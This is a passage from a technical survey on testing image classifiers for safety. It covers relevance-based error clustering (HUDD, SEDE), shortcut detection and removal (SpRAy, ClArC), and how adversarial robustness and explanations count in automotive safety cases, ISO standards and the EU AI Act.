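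Yang and colleagues' results support coverage-guided testing for a different reason. DeepHunter found fewer errors than the gradient attacks did, but retraining on the gradient attacks' examples did not repair the errors that DeepHunter had found. This was true even when DeepHunter was limited to the kinds of change also available to a gradient attack. Coverage-guided tests may therefore reveal weaknesses that the attacks miss. A comparison with equally varied changes made without coverage guidance would show whether the guidance is responsible.

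The doubts these critical studies raise about older coverage criteria apply at least in part to DeepImportance, because Gerasimou and colleagues cite its similar behaviour to those criteria as a point in its favour. However, the studies did not examine DeepImportance itself, and most of the criteria they did examine treat all neurons alike, a fault that selecting neurons by relevance was meant to correct. The DeepImportance experiments did not include a direct test, which would involve drawing many natural test sets of equal size and checking whether those with higher importance-driven coverage reveal more fault groups or kill more mutants.

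## Using relevance to find the causes of errors and hidden shortcuts

Testing a large network can produce thousands of errors. To judge how dangerous they are, or to collect training data that would prevent them, engineers need to know what the misclassified inputs have in common. Relevance maps can help sort these inputs into groups. The maps can also expose a *shortcut*, a feature such as a watermark that predicts the label in the available data but is not what the task is about. If a shortcut also works on the test images, as average brightness did for the pedestrian detector, neither the accuracy nor the list of errors reveals it.

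### Grouping errors by relevance

In *Supporting DNN Safety Analysis and Retraining through Heatmap-based Unsupervised Learning*, Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2020) present HUDD, a method for finding groups of related errors. They developed it with IEE, a Luxembourg company that makes sensors for car interiors. One of IEE's networks classifies a driver's gaze into one of eight directions from a picture of the eye. Its training and test images come from UnityEyes, a simulator that renders eyes.

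UnityEyes produces very few images in which the head is turned as far as it will go. In that position one eye is barely visible, and the network may misjudge the gaze. But so few test images show it that the network could fail on all of them and still keep its accuracy of 96%. HUDD is meant to bring such rare conditions to an engineer's attention. It works as follows:

1. Run LRP on every misclassified test image and record the relevance of every neuron in each internal layer.
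2. For each layer, calculate the Euclidean distance between the relevance maps of every pair of images.
3. Put each image in its own cluster, then repeatedly merge the two clusters whose union increases the variance within clusters the least.
4. Choose the number of clusters and the layer that give compact groups.
5. Have engineers look at a few images from each *root-cause cluster* and work out what they share.
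6. Collect new images, select the ones whose maps are closest to the clusters, label them, and retrain the network.

Fahmy and colleagues use internal layers because these ignore details such as the background. In fully connected layers they apply the positive-only rule.

Suppose the correct class is A whenever x2 is positive. The small network then misclassifies (4, 1) and (5, 1), where h2 is too large, and (−2, 1) and (−3, 1), where both hidden neurons output zero. If the score for B is again 2·h2, the relevances of h1 and h2 for the answer B are (0, 6) at (4, 1), (0, 8) at (5, 1), and (0, 0) at the other two points. Clustering these relevances separates the errors with a large h2 from those where both neurons output zero.

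To choose the number of clusters K, HUDD calculates

(1/K) · Σ_j D_j · |C_j| / |C|,

where D_j is the average distance between the maps in cluster j, |C_j| is the number of images in that cluster, and |C| is the number of images in all clusters. In the example, this measure is 5 for one cluster, 0.5 for two and 0 for three. HUDD stops where the steep fall ends, which here is at two clusters. It repeats the calculation for every layer and keeps the layer with the lowest value.

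For the gaze network, some clusters contained eyes with barely visible pupils, and others contained gaze angles close to the border between two classes. The eyes in another cluster looked straight ahead, a direction for which the network had no class. More training images can help with borderline angles, but a missing class requires a change to the network's design. This distinction would not have been obvious from a list of 5,371 errors.

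### How well the clusters matched known conditions

Fahmy and colleagues applied HUDD to six networks for typical automotive tasks. Four used simulated images, while the networks for traffic signs and eyeglasses used photographs. The last column assumes that an engineer looks at five images per cluster.

| Network | Accuracy | Errors | Clusters | Share of errors to inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
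| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 5,371 | 16 | 1.5% |
| Open or closed eyes | 88.03% | 506 | 14 | 13.8% |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 1,580 | 17 | 5.4% |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99% | 1,554 | 71 | 22.8% |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 2,317 | 20 | 4.3% |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 838 | 14 | 8.4% |

The landmark network has more clusters because Fahmy and colleagues analysed seven parts of the face separately. Computing the clusters took 40 minutes to 14 hours per network.

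The researchers interpreted the clusters using the simulator's records of settings such as gaze angle and eyelid opening for each image, rather than asking engineers to interpret them. If the images in a cluster share a condition, at least one setting should vary less within the cluster than among all the errors. At least one setting had at least 50% less variance in every gaze and head-pose cluster, in 96% of the landmark clusters and in 57% of the clusters for open or closed eyes.

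They then checked whether such settings were plausible causes. For three networks, they listed values at which they expected trouble, such as the borders between gaze classes. A cluster passed if one of the listed settings had at least 50% less variance and an average close to one of those values. Of the clusters assessed, 13 of 15 passed for gaze, 15 of 17 for head pose and 8 of 14 for open or closed eyes.

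This second test is easier to pass than it sounds, because half of all possible angles qualify. The eight gaze borders are 45 degrees apart, and an average within 11.25 degrees of a border counted as close. The researchers did not report how often randomly formed clusters would pass. The settings that identified the gaze clusters were gaze angle, eyelid opening and distance from the centre of the eye, not head angle, so it is unclear whether HUDD would have found the turned heads that motivated it. Head position did appear among the settings for the network that detects closed eyes.

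A more basic limitation is that the analysis includes only errors. If every image in a cluster has a gaze angle near a border, engineers still need to know how often the network is right at such angles, because a condition that is just as common among correct answers does not explain the errors.

### What retraining gained

HUDD also uses the clusters to decide which new images are worth labelling. For each cluster, it selects

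0.3 · (number of test images) · (error rate) · (cluster's share of the errors).

For the gaze network, this came to 1,615 of 72,500 new images. HUDD then duplicates images until all clusters are the same size, so rare causes have the same weight in training as common ones.

Fahmy and colleagues compared HUDD with two methods that label the same number of randomly chosen images. One retrains the network on all of these images, and the other retrains it only on those it got wrong. The table shows averages over ten runs.

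| Network | Before | After HUDD | After the better random method | HUDD's advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze direction | 95.95% | 96.23% | 95.80% | 0.43 |
| Open or closed eyes | 88.03% | 94.41% | 92.33% | 2.08 |
| Head pose | 44.07% | 68.13% | 66.73% | 1.40 |
| Facial landmarks | 44.99% | 75.23% | 73.83% | 1.40 |
| Traffic signs | 81.65% | 93.03% | 92.73% | 0.30 |
| Eyeglasses | 84.12% | 97.04% | 96.67% | 0.37 |

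The paper emphasises its largest gain, 30.24 percentage points for facial landmarks, but selecting images at random gained 28.84 points. The original training set contained only six simulated faces, and the test set used a different one. The new images added two more faces, so most of the improvement probably came from the greater variety rather than from choosing images by relevance.

HUDD beat random selection on all six networks, but never by much more than two points. The comparison leaves out alternatives that need little computation, such as labelling the images with the least certain predictions, as AdaStop does. The experiment therefore shows that targeted selection has a small benefit, but not that the targeting requires LRP.

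### Turning a cluster into a rule

Even with a good cluster, an engineer may miss part of the condition that causes the errors. For example, they may notice that all the drivers have turned their heads to the left but not that the errors also require light from a certain angle. Fahmy, Pastore and colleagues (2022) try to solve this problem in *Simulator-based explanation and debugging of hazard-triggering events in DNN-based safety-critical systems* with SEDE, which describes each cluster in terms of simulator settings.

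SEDE starts with the clusters that HUDD finds among misclassified photographs. For each cluster, it looks for simulator settings that produce similar relevance maps. A simulated image i belongs to the cluster if

distance(i, m) / r ≤ 1,

where m is the *medoid*, the image with the smallest average distance to the others, and r is the distance from m to the farthest image in the cluster. The search uses a *genetic algorithm*, which repeatedly alters and recombines a population of settings and keeps the best ones. It runs three times:

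- The first run generates varied images that belong to the cluster.
- The next run finds an image close to each of these that the network gets wrong.
- The last run finds an image close to each error that the network gets right.

A rule-learning program then looks for settings that separate the errors from the correct answers. In one example, its rules predict an error if the head is turned by more than 50.34 degrees, or if it is turned between 30 and 50.34 degrees and also tilted by more than 60 degrees.

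Closely matched pairs make the thresholds precise. In the small network, an error at (3.1, 1) and a correct answer at (2.9, 1) place the threshold for x1 between 2.9 and 3.1. But these rules compare one setting at a time with a fixed number. The true boundary, x1 = 3·x2, depends on both inputs, so a short list of rules can only approximate it.

Fahmy and colleagues tested SEDE on two head-pose networks and a landmark network, which had 31 clusters in total. The simulators could generate images for 27 clusters, and SEDE found errors for 26 of them. The researchers suspect jewellery, which their simulator cannot draw, caused the errors in the remaining cluster. In 25 of the 26 clusters, at least one setting varied over 80% less than in randomly generated images.

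SEDE also allows a check that HUDD lacked. If a rule describes a real cause of errors, the network should do worse on new images that satisfy the rule than on random ones. A cluster alone can't show this, because it contains only images that the network got wrong. Accuracy fell by as much as 80% in the regions that the rules described, and retraining with images from those regions improved accuracy by up to 18 percentage points.

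The rules still describe simulated pictures, which are linked to the original photographs by similar relevance maps. If different problems produce similar maps, a rule may describe the wrong condition. The evidence for head pose is also narrow, because all 500 test photographs show the same person. The three searches took about 80 hours per cluster with the simpler simulator and about 400 with the more realistic one.

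### Clusters from ordinary image features

HUDD and SEDE both rely on the assumption that relevance is a good basis for grouping errors. Attaoui, Fahmy and colleagues tested this assumption in *Supporting Safety Analysis of Image-processing DNNs through Clustering-based Approaches* (2023) by comparing 99 combinations of image description, data reduction and clustering methods. Several of these researchers had invented HUDD, which makes any unfavourable result for it more credible.

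The main alternative to relevance was to run each image through a network already trained on ImageNet, such as VGG-16, and describe the image by that network's internal activations. These features capture what the image looks like but contain no information about the network under test.

To know the right grouping in advance, Attaoui and colleagues took images that six car-related networks had classified correctly and altered them until the networks failed. They blurred or darkened some pictures, for example, and added noise, sunglasses or a hand across the face to others. They measured two things:

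- *Purity* is the largest share of a cluster's images that have the same alteration.
- *Coverage* is the share of alterations for which some cluster consists of at least 90% images with that alteration.

They also examined natural errors in three of the networks, using conditions known from the simulator, such as a gaze angle near a border. For these errors, a condition counted as covered if it was the most common one in at least one cluster. All the combinations in the table use UMAP, which reduces the description of each image to two numbers, and DBSCAN, which finds dense groups of points.

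| Description of the images | Purity, added problems | Coverage, added problems | Purity, natural errors | Coverage, natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance in the layer HUDD selects | 63.1% | 76.7% | 92% | 91% |
| Relevance of the pixels | 60.4% | 65.0% | 86% | 70% |
| VGG-16 | 94.3% | 96.7% | 87% | 100% |
| ResNet-50 | 94.9% | 93.3% | 87% | 95% |
| Inception-V3 | 90.7% | 100% | 84% | 94% |
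| VGG-16, trained further on the test images | 40.4% | 16.7% | 53% | 77% |

For the problems added to the images, ordinary features worked clearly better than relevance. Attaoui and colleagues explain that blur, noise and darkness affect the whole picture, while a relevance map shows which parts influenced the network's answer. Two blurred faces may have different maps if one has a shadow on the mouth and the other on the eyes, even though blur caused both errors.

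On the natural errors, HUDD's relevances produced the purest clusters of all 99 combinations but missed some conditions that the VGG-16 features covered. Attaoui and colleagues recommend VGG-16 because overlooking a dangerous condition is worse than having a few unrelated images in a cluster.

These figures have two weaknesses. For the added problems, the paper's detailed results show a purity of 59% to 70% for HUDD's relevances on the gaze, eye and head-pose networks, but a summary of the same experiment gives 99%. The paper does not explain the difference, which is large enough to affect how far HUDD falls behind its rivals. Attaoui and colleagues also dropped HUDD's original clustering method after a preliminary test on one network, so the table compares relevance with other features rather than the original HUDD with its rivals.

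The added problems may also favour ordinary features, because each cause is by definition visible in the picture. Relevance might be more useful when the fault lies in the network, such as the wrong weight on h2 from the first section. Researchers could test this by damaging a network in several known ways and checking which method groups the errors by type of damage.

Rare causes remained difficult for every method. The VGG-16 combination covered all the problems that made up at least 18% of the errors, but only 85% of the less frequent ones. None of the eight leading combinations did well on problems that made up less than 5% of the errors, such as a turned head that occurs in a handful of images.

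### When similar maps share a cause

The VGG-16 combination produced 174 clusters for the 28 problems it covered, about six per problem, so engineers can't infer the number of causes from the number of clusters. The same caution applies to Aghababaeyan and colleagues' fault counts in the previous section.

Relevance clustering can separate errors that share a cause, because the maps depend on the size of the score. In the small network, (40, 10) fails for the same reason as (4, 1), since all its values are ten times larger. Its hidden relevances are (0, 60). If HUDD forms two clusters from this error and the four earlier ones, it puts (40, 10) in one cluster and both the strong-h2 and silent-neuron errors in the other. HUDD rescales the relevances, but it uses the same minimum and maximum for every image in a layer, so the ratios between distances don't change. Dividing each map by its own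 total would help here, but it would also hide differences in total relevance that may matter elsewhere.

Inputs that the network classifies correctly can also have maps similar to those of errors. At (−2, −1) both hidden neurons are inactive, as they are at (−2, 1), so the maps are identical, but B is the correct answer at (−2, −1) because x2 is negative. HUDD has this problem when it selects images for retraining, because every new image is closest to some error cluster, even if the network handles that image well. HUDD reduces the problem by limiting the number of images per cluster, but an engineer has to label the images to learn which ones are errors.

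In the last step, a person has to name the cause. Attaoui and colleagues cite their earlier user study, in which people correctly identified a cluster's cause from five random images. That study used clusters based on VGG-16 features, whose images look alike, so the result may not carry over to relevance clusters. In two head-pose clusters that matched none of the expected conditions, Fahmy and colleagues noticed visible white teeth, which were absent from the training images, and suggested that the teeth confused the network. Their explanation is plausible, but people can find something in common among almost any few pictures.

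Changing only the suspected cause tests the explanation. If painting over the teeth corrects the answers, and adding teeth to images the network gets right causes errors, the explanation is well supported. If neither change has an effect, the teeth just happened to appear in that cluster. The same experiment works for correct answers, where there is no error to draw attention to a possible shortcut.

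### The source tag on the horse photographs

In the early twentieth century, a horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to the unconscious body language of the people asking the questions. In *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (2019), Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues named a similar problem in machine learning after the horse. They examined a *Fisher vector* image classifier trained on the Pascal VOC photographs. This older design summarises small patches of an image, and they had adapted LRP to work with it.

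The classifier recognised horses about as well as a deep neural network did. But in many photographs, the relevance lay on text in the corner that named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, and when they pasted it onto a picture of a car, the answer changed to "horse". These two tests are much stronger evidence that the classifier relied on the tag than the relevance map alone, and they do not depend on whether LRP is faithful in general.

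A person can find the tag this way only by looking at the right map. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore introduced *spectral relevance analysis*, or SpRAy, which searches a whole dataset for unusual patterns. It computes a relevance map for every image of a class, shrinks the maps to a common size, and links each map to the ones most similar to it. *Spectral clustering* then divides the resulting graph into groups with few links between them.

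The small network can illustrate the method. Let a third input x3 be 1 if an image has a watermark and 0 otherwise, and let it add 3·x3 to the score. Four images that belong to class A give the following results under the basic rule:

| Input (x1, x2, x3) | Score | Relevance | Score without the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1, 1) | 2 | (−4, 3, 3) | −1 |
| (5, 1, 1) | 1 | (−5, 3, 3) | −2 |
| (1, 2, 0) | 3 | (1, 2, 0) | 3 |
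| (1, 3, 0) | 4 | (1, 3, 0) | 4 |

All four answers are correct, so accuracy is 100%. The maps nevertheless form two groups, depending on whether the image has a watermark.

SpRAy finds the number of groups from the graph's *Laplacian*, L = D − W, where W is the table of link strengths and D is a diagonal table with the total strength of each image's links. L has one zero eigenvalue for each completely separate group. Suppose a link of strength 1 connects the two watermarked images, another of strength 1 connects the two others, and a single link of strength 0.1 connects the two pairs. The eigenvalues are then about 0, 0.1, 2 and 2.1. Two are close to zero and the next is much larger, which indicates two groups.

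SpRAy found four strategies for the horse photographs. The classifier relied on a horse and its rider in some images and on wooden hurdles and similar surroundings in others. The other two strategies both used the source tag, one in upright photographs and the other in wide ones. Here, too, a single cause produced more than one cluster, because resizing the maps to a common size put the tag in a different place in each group. A watermark that moved freely around the image would be even harder to find from pixel maps. Clustering the relevances of an internal layer could avoid this problem if some neurons respond to the watermark wherever it appears.

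SpRAy also drew attention to how the deep network handled aeroplanes. Some of the relevance lay on borders that a program had added to make the photographs square. A person looking only at the original photographs would not have seen these borders.

A group that stands out is not necessarily a shortcut. Hurdles do make a horse more likely. Whether a classifier may use them depends on its purpose, so someone who knows that purpose has to decide. Hurdles could be acceptable evidence for sorting holiday photographs but not for a car that must recognise a horse on the road.

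### Removing a shortcut

The simplest remedy is to change the data and retrain. Developers can crop out the tags or paste them onto pictures of every class, so that the tags no longer predict the label. This works if they can recognise and edit the shortcut in every image, which is easy for a fixed line of text but hard for something like the lighting in a hospital's photographs.

In 2017, Andrew Ross and colleagues proposed a different approach, called "right for the right reasons". A person marks the parts of each training image that should not matter, and training penalizes large gradients there. In the watermark example, the gradient for x3 is 3, so the penalty pushes the weight of x3 towards zero. However, training may improve the explanation without removing the network's dependence on the marked parts, since someone who controls a network can train it to give misleading explanations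 (see the section on explanation attacks). Developers therefore need to test the network on images with and without the watermark instead of relying on a new relevance map.

Christopher Anders and colleagues introduced *class artifact compensation*, or ClArC, in a paper published in 2022. It looks for the direction v in a layer's activations that distinguishes images with the shortcut from images without it. One version adds this direction to examples of all classes and trains the network further, so that it learns to ignore the shortcut. The other version needs no retraining and replaces each activation vector a with

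a′ = a − ((a − m)·v)·v,

where v has length 1 and m is the average activation of images without the shortcut. In the small network, if h3 is the neuron that carries the watermark, this sets h3 to zero and restores the original score f.

The correction makes the answers at (4, 1, 1) and (5, 1, 1) wrong, so accuracy on the four images drops from 100% to 50%. The lower figure is a better estimate of the network's accuracy on similar images without watermarks, because the network never had good evidence for those two images. To measure the correction's benefit, developers need test images in which the shortcut points to the wrong class. For example, (0.5, −0.5) belongs to class B and has a score of −2. Adding a watermark raises the score to 1 and produces an error, which the correction removes.

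Removing a direction can also damage legitimate evidence if the network stores several features in overlapping directions. In the earlier example of superposition, three features share a plane at angles of 120 degrees. Removing one feature's direction lowers the reading of each remaining feature, when active, from 1 to 0.75. It also strengthens the interference between the remaining two from −0.5 to −0.75, which makes the presence of one harder to distinguish from the absence of the other.

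## What the two tools count for in a safety argument

After developers repair a group of errors or remove a shortcut, someone must still decide whether the network is good enough to use. In safety engineering, that decision rests on a *safety case*, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) ties the definition to one application in one operating environment. A detector that is safe enough for a slow delivery robot therefore needs a new safety case before it is used in a car.

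### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a claim such as "this car is acceptably safe". Its argument divides that claim into smaller ones until evidence such as test results can support each one directly. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) want every division to be deductive, so that the smaller claims together imply the larger one. Generalising from samples then happens only in the step from the evidence to the smallest claims, where an assessor can see it.

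"The Missing Link: Developing a Safety Case for Perception Components in Automated Driving" finds that safety cases for automated driving usually make claims about the vehicle's crashes and the network's accuracy without showing how one affects the other. To connect them, the paper proposes identifying *hazardous misperception patterns*, each of which combines a driving scenario with a sequence of perception errors that would cause a crash in it. Missing a distant road user in one frame is usually harmless, but missing one within 20 metres in many frames may not be.

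With invented figures, a small safety case for a pedestrian detector in town traffic by day could contain these claims:

1. The detector's errors cause at most 5 collisions with pedestrians per 100 million hours of driving.
2. Such a collision happens only if a pedestrian steps out close ahead and the detector misses them for at least three frames in a row.
3. Pedestrians step out like this at most once per 1,000 hours, and at most half of such misses end in a collision.
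4. The detector misses the pedestrian for three frames in a row in at most 1 of 10,000 such encounters.
5. Small changes to an image do not make a detected pedestrian disappear.
6. The detector responds to pedestrians, not to something that merely accompanies them in the data.

Claims 2 to 4 imply claim 1, because 1/1,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/2 is 5 in 100 million. Claims 5 and 6 are meant to make claim 4 more credible.

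Accuracy on single frames cannot establish claim 4. Suppose the detector misses pedestrians in 1% of frames. If the misses were independent, the probability of a miss in all of any three given frames would be one in a million, a hundred times lower than the claim requires. But successive frames look alike, and if the cause of a miss lasts for the whole encounter, the probability is close to 1 in 100, a hundred times higher than required.

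Zhao and colleagues would support a claim like this by combining evidence of failure-free operation with what assessors already believe from the development process. Their method, *conservative Bayesian inference*, needs only a partial statement of that belief and assumes the worst case consistent with it. For example, if an assessor starts out 90% confident that the detector fails in at most 1 of 100,000 encounters, about 8,300 independent encounters without a failure would give 95% confidence in claim 4. An assessor who starts out only 50% confident would need about 32,700.

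Attacks and relevance maps could help justify that initial confidence. Their contribution is hard to quantify, because no obvious rule converts a robust accuracy of 75% or a set of convincing maps into "90% confident". Zhao and colleagues consider evidence of robustness around single inputs not enough by itself to justify a claim about the safety of the whole system.

### What each finding can support

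A successful attack refutes claim 5 for one image and one budget, provided the label is still correct. In the small network, the error at (2.3, 0.7) disproves the claim that no change of up to 0.3 alters the answer at (2, 1). It is much less certain how far a successful attack counts against claim 4. At 20 frames per second, one altered frame makes the detector fail for a twentieth of a second, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 70 centimetres in that time. To cause a collision, the error has to persist while the car and the pedestrian move, and something in real traffic has to produce it.

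If the attack fails, the testers can claim at most that the attacks they ran, with the effort they used, found no error within the budget on these images. An error may still exist, as in the small network, where FGSM and PGD both miss one at (1, 2) with a budget of 1.3. An assessor therefore needs to know which attacks the testers ran, with how many steps and random starts, and whether they adapted any of them to the network's defences.

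A certificate rules out every attack within its budget, but it covers only one image, and the certified answer may be wrong. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 2* (2023), a standard on formal proofs, contrasts such local guarantees with global ones, which hold for all inputs. The small network has a global property. Whenever x2 is zero or negative, x1 + x2 is no larger than x1 − x2, so h1 is no larger than h2 and f cannot be positive. If the correct class is A exactly when x2 is positive, this proves that the network never wrongly answers A.

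That proof was possible because the condition "x2 is positive" is easy to write down. The ISO/IEC standard gives aircraft collision avoidance as a practical case, since the inputs to such a system have a clear meaning. Nobody can state "the image contains a pedestrian" as a condition on pixels, so claim 4 cannot be proved in the same way.

A relevance map that outlines the pedestrian is consistent with claim 6, but it adds little support if a faulty detector would often produce a similar map. Suppose one detector in ten relies on a shortcut, and the map outlines the pedestrian for 95% of the sound detectors and 60% of the faulty ones. A map that outlines the pedestrian lowers the probability of a shortcut from 10% to 6.6%, while one that doesn't raises it to 47%. To support a stronger claim, testers can cover the pedestrian and then the background, and compare the effects on the score. This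 would show what the detector's answer depends on in that image, though perhaps not in others.

A root-cause cluster can contribute directly to claim 4. Suppose HUDD groups misses in which the sun is low, and new test images confirm that the detector misses 8% of pedestrians in such light. Low sun lasts for the whole encounter, so these misses may well continue for three frames. If 2% of encounters happen in low sun, this condition alone could cause failures in 16 of 10,000 encounters (0.02 × 0.08), 16 times the limit. The developers would have to retrain the detector or exclude low sun from the stated use. There may still be other causes that are absent from the test images or too rare to form a cluster.

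### What the standards require and suggest

In ISO and IEC standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility. ISO 26262 requires car makers to produce a safety case, but it has no tests designed for neural networks. It deals with malfunctions, such as a broken sensor or a programming fault. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise because the intended function is inadequate, even when nothing is broken. For example, a detector might miss a person in low sun. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, which a separate standard covers.

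ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 to adapt both standards to AI and had listed it for revision by February 2026. According to the introduction to ISO's August 2024 draft, the specification gives no detailed requirements for reaching an acceptable risk because the uses of AI are too varied and the technology changes too quickly. Developers instead have to build an argument for each project.

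The technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469 covers industry in general. India has adopted it unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Its first part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2021), is an overview that lists adversarial examples among the issues to consider when choosing test data. The second part is the standard on formal proofs. The third, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks — Part 3* (2025), covers statistical methods and is closest to the attacks described earlier. It is a draft, and voting on it had closed according to ISO/IEC's status entry of 28 April 2026.

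| Document | Adversarial examples | Relevance maps |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/PAS 8800 | An annex of possible measures includes robust learning | The same annex includes saliency maps |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Generating them is one option for finding unstable behaviour | Heatmaps are useful, but not sufficient alone |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Proofs can cover natural or adversarial changes | Developers should check relevance if a person could do the same task |
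| ISO/IEC 24029-3 (draft) | Testers can use FGSM, PGD or other methods | An analysis holds for one input at a time and involves subjective judgement |

None of these passages requires an attack or a relevance map. The draft of Part 3 does require developers to set and justify a pass mark before they measure robustness, so they can't choose one to suit the result. But developers can choose which attack to use. A developer could use FGSM alone, and gradient masking would then make a vulnerable network look robust. The draft also recommends that developers check robustness again if the final hardware computes with different numerical precision.

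Part 2 gives relevance a larger role than the other documents do. Developers state in advance which inputs ought to matter most, then check whether they do. For a network that recognises vehicles, for example, they might require the most relevant pixels to lie on the wheels. The standard presents this as a way to show that a network performs well for the correct reasons. It also recommends a procedure for settling disagreements, such as a vote, because experts may differ widely on which results are acceptable.

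ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, describes explanation methods and leaves the choice to developers. In a March 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency says applicants should verify that a trained model is stable and copes with adverse conditions. The paper treats explanations for developers and investigators separately from those for pilots and other users.

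### The EU AI Act

Unlike the standards, the EU's AI Act is law, and it mentions adversarial examples by name. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Its paragraph on cybersecurity requires providers, where appropriate, to take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model err. The article does not specify which attacks to test against, what perturbation size to allow, or what minimum robust accuracy to reach.

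Article 13 requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough that the organisations deploying them can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe, where applicable, the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. Article 14 requires that the people who oversee the system be able to interpret its output correctly, taking into account the tools available. Neither article mentions heatmaps or any other attribution method.

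None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them in 2026 through an amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) says these dates are fixed, whether or not the supporting standards are ready.

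A provider who follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the EU has listed in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. A provider who tests robustness according to ISO/IEC 24029 is therefore not currently presumed to comply on that basis.

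Articles 13 to 15 do not apply directly to a car's pedestrian detector, because the Act leaves vehicles and aircraft to their own approval rules. The European Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes new rules on AI in vehicles and aircraft.

### Security against an attacker or safety in ordinary use

Engineers disagree about whether adversarial examples belong at the centre of a safety case. One view starts from the probability of failure in use, which Zhao and colleagues write as

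Σ over all inputs x of [1 if the network errs on x, otherwise 0] · O(x),

where O(x) is the probability that x occurs in operation. An adversarial example that never occurs outside a laboratory adds nothing to this sum. Riccio and Tonella's objection to pixel-level attacks rests on the same point.

The classifiers on RobustBench show what is at stake. The most robust CIFAR-10 network under L∞ errs on 6.4% of ordinary images and 24.7% of attacked ones, while the best ordinary network errs on 0.5% of ordinary images. Assume that the ordinary network errs on every attacked image. If an attacker alters a share q of all images, the two networks fail equally often when

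0.064·(1 − q) + 0.247·q = 0.005·(1 − q) + q,

which gives a q of about 7%. Below that share, the robust network makes more errors overall. Few people expect attackers to control 7% of what a car's camera sees.

The opposing view is that an average over all images is the wrong measure when there is an attacker, because attackers choose where and when to act. TR 5469 cites attacks that used physical stickers on objects. A sticker at one busy crossing could affect every passing car with the same detector, where an error is most dangerous. Attacks could therefore affect a tiny share of all images but a large share of the encounters that matter for claim 4.

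Worst-case tests can also be relevant when there is no attacker. If sensor noise shifts each input of the small network by at most 0.1, the certificate of 0.167 at (2, 1) guarantees that the noise cannot change the answer there. TR 5469 notes that hardware faults or noise may shift a model's output considerably. Rain and fog, however, change an image far more than the usual budgets allow, so robustness within such a budget is weak evidence of how a network will perform in bad weather.

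The documents classify adversarial examples differently. TR 5469 places them under malicious inputs and the AI Act places them under cybersecurity, but the draft of Part 3 counts resistance to them as part of robustness within the intended domain of use. TR 5469 also states in a note that the properties needed to resist attacks can conflict with those needed for functional safety. A likely example is that adversarial training makes networks less accurate.

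For the pedestrian detector, a separate claim about attacks in the safety case would resolve much of the dispute. Robust accuracy belongs under that claim, together with an analysis of who could alter the camera's view and how. An error found by an attack can still lead engineers to a weakness that also causes errors without an attack, but they would need images from normal driving to estimate how often.

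### Evidence for an assessor or an aid for developers

The main reason to show explanations to an assessor is that a detector relying on a shortcut, such as average brightness, can satisfy every statistical claim based on its tests. Claim 6 addresses this risk, and an assessor who ignored explanations might have no evidence for that claim. The relevance property in Part 2 rests on similar reasoning.

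Earlier sections described two weaknesses that count against using relevance maps as safety evidence. Maps from the positive-only rule may hardly depend on a network's upper layers, and small changes to an image can move the relevance elsewhere. TR 5469 also warns that an account of a network's middle layers cannot justify safe behaviour alone, because unexplained processes in other layers may invalidate it. The draft of Part 3 adds that generalising from maps of single inputs amplifies the bias of whoever interprets them. Developers also have a conflict of interest, because they want approval and usually choose the images, the propagation rule and the colours of the heatmap.

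An assessor can reduce these problems by choosing the images and fixing the rule beforehand, and by asking for a removal test on each image. But the removal test then provides most of the evidence. With the horse photographs, LRP singled out the source tag from the many details the researchers might have tested, but it was editing the pictures that showed the classifier used the tag. This is a reason to use relevance maps for debugging, and to give assessors the results of the experiments that the maps suggested.

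Explanations may also be useful after an accident, when investigators want to know why the detector missed a particular pedestrian and don't need to generalise from that image to all others. They can test a suspected cause by altering the image and running the network again. TR 5469 also lists this use, but it is possible only if the car recorded the camera images.
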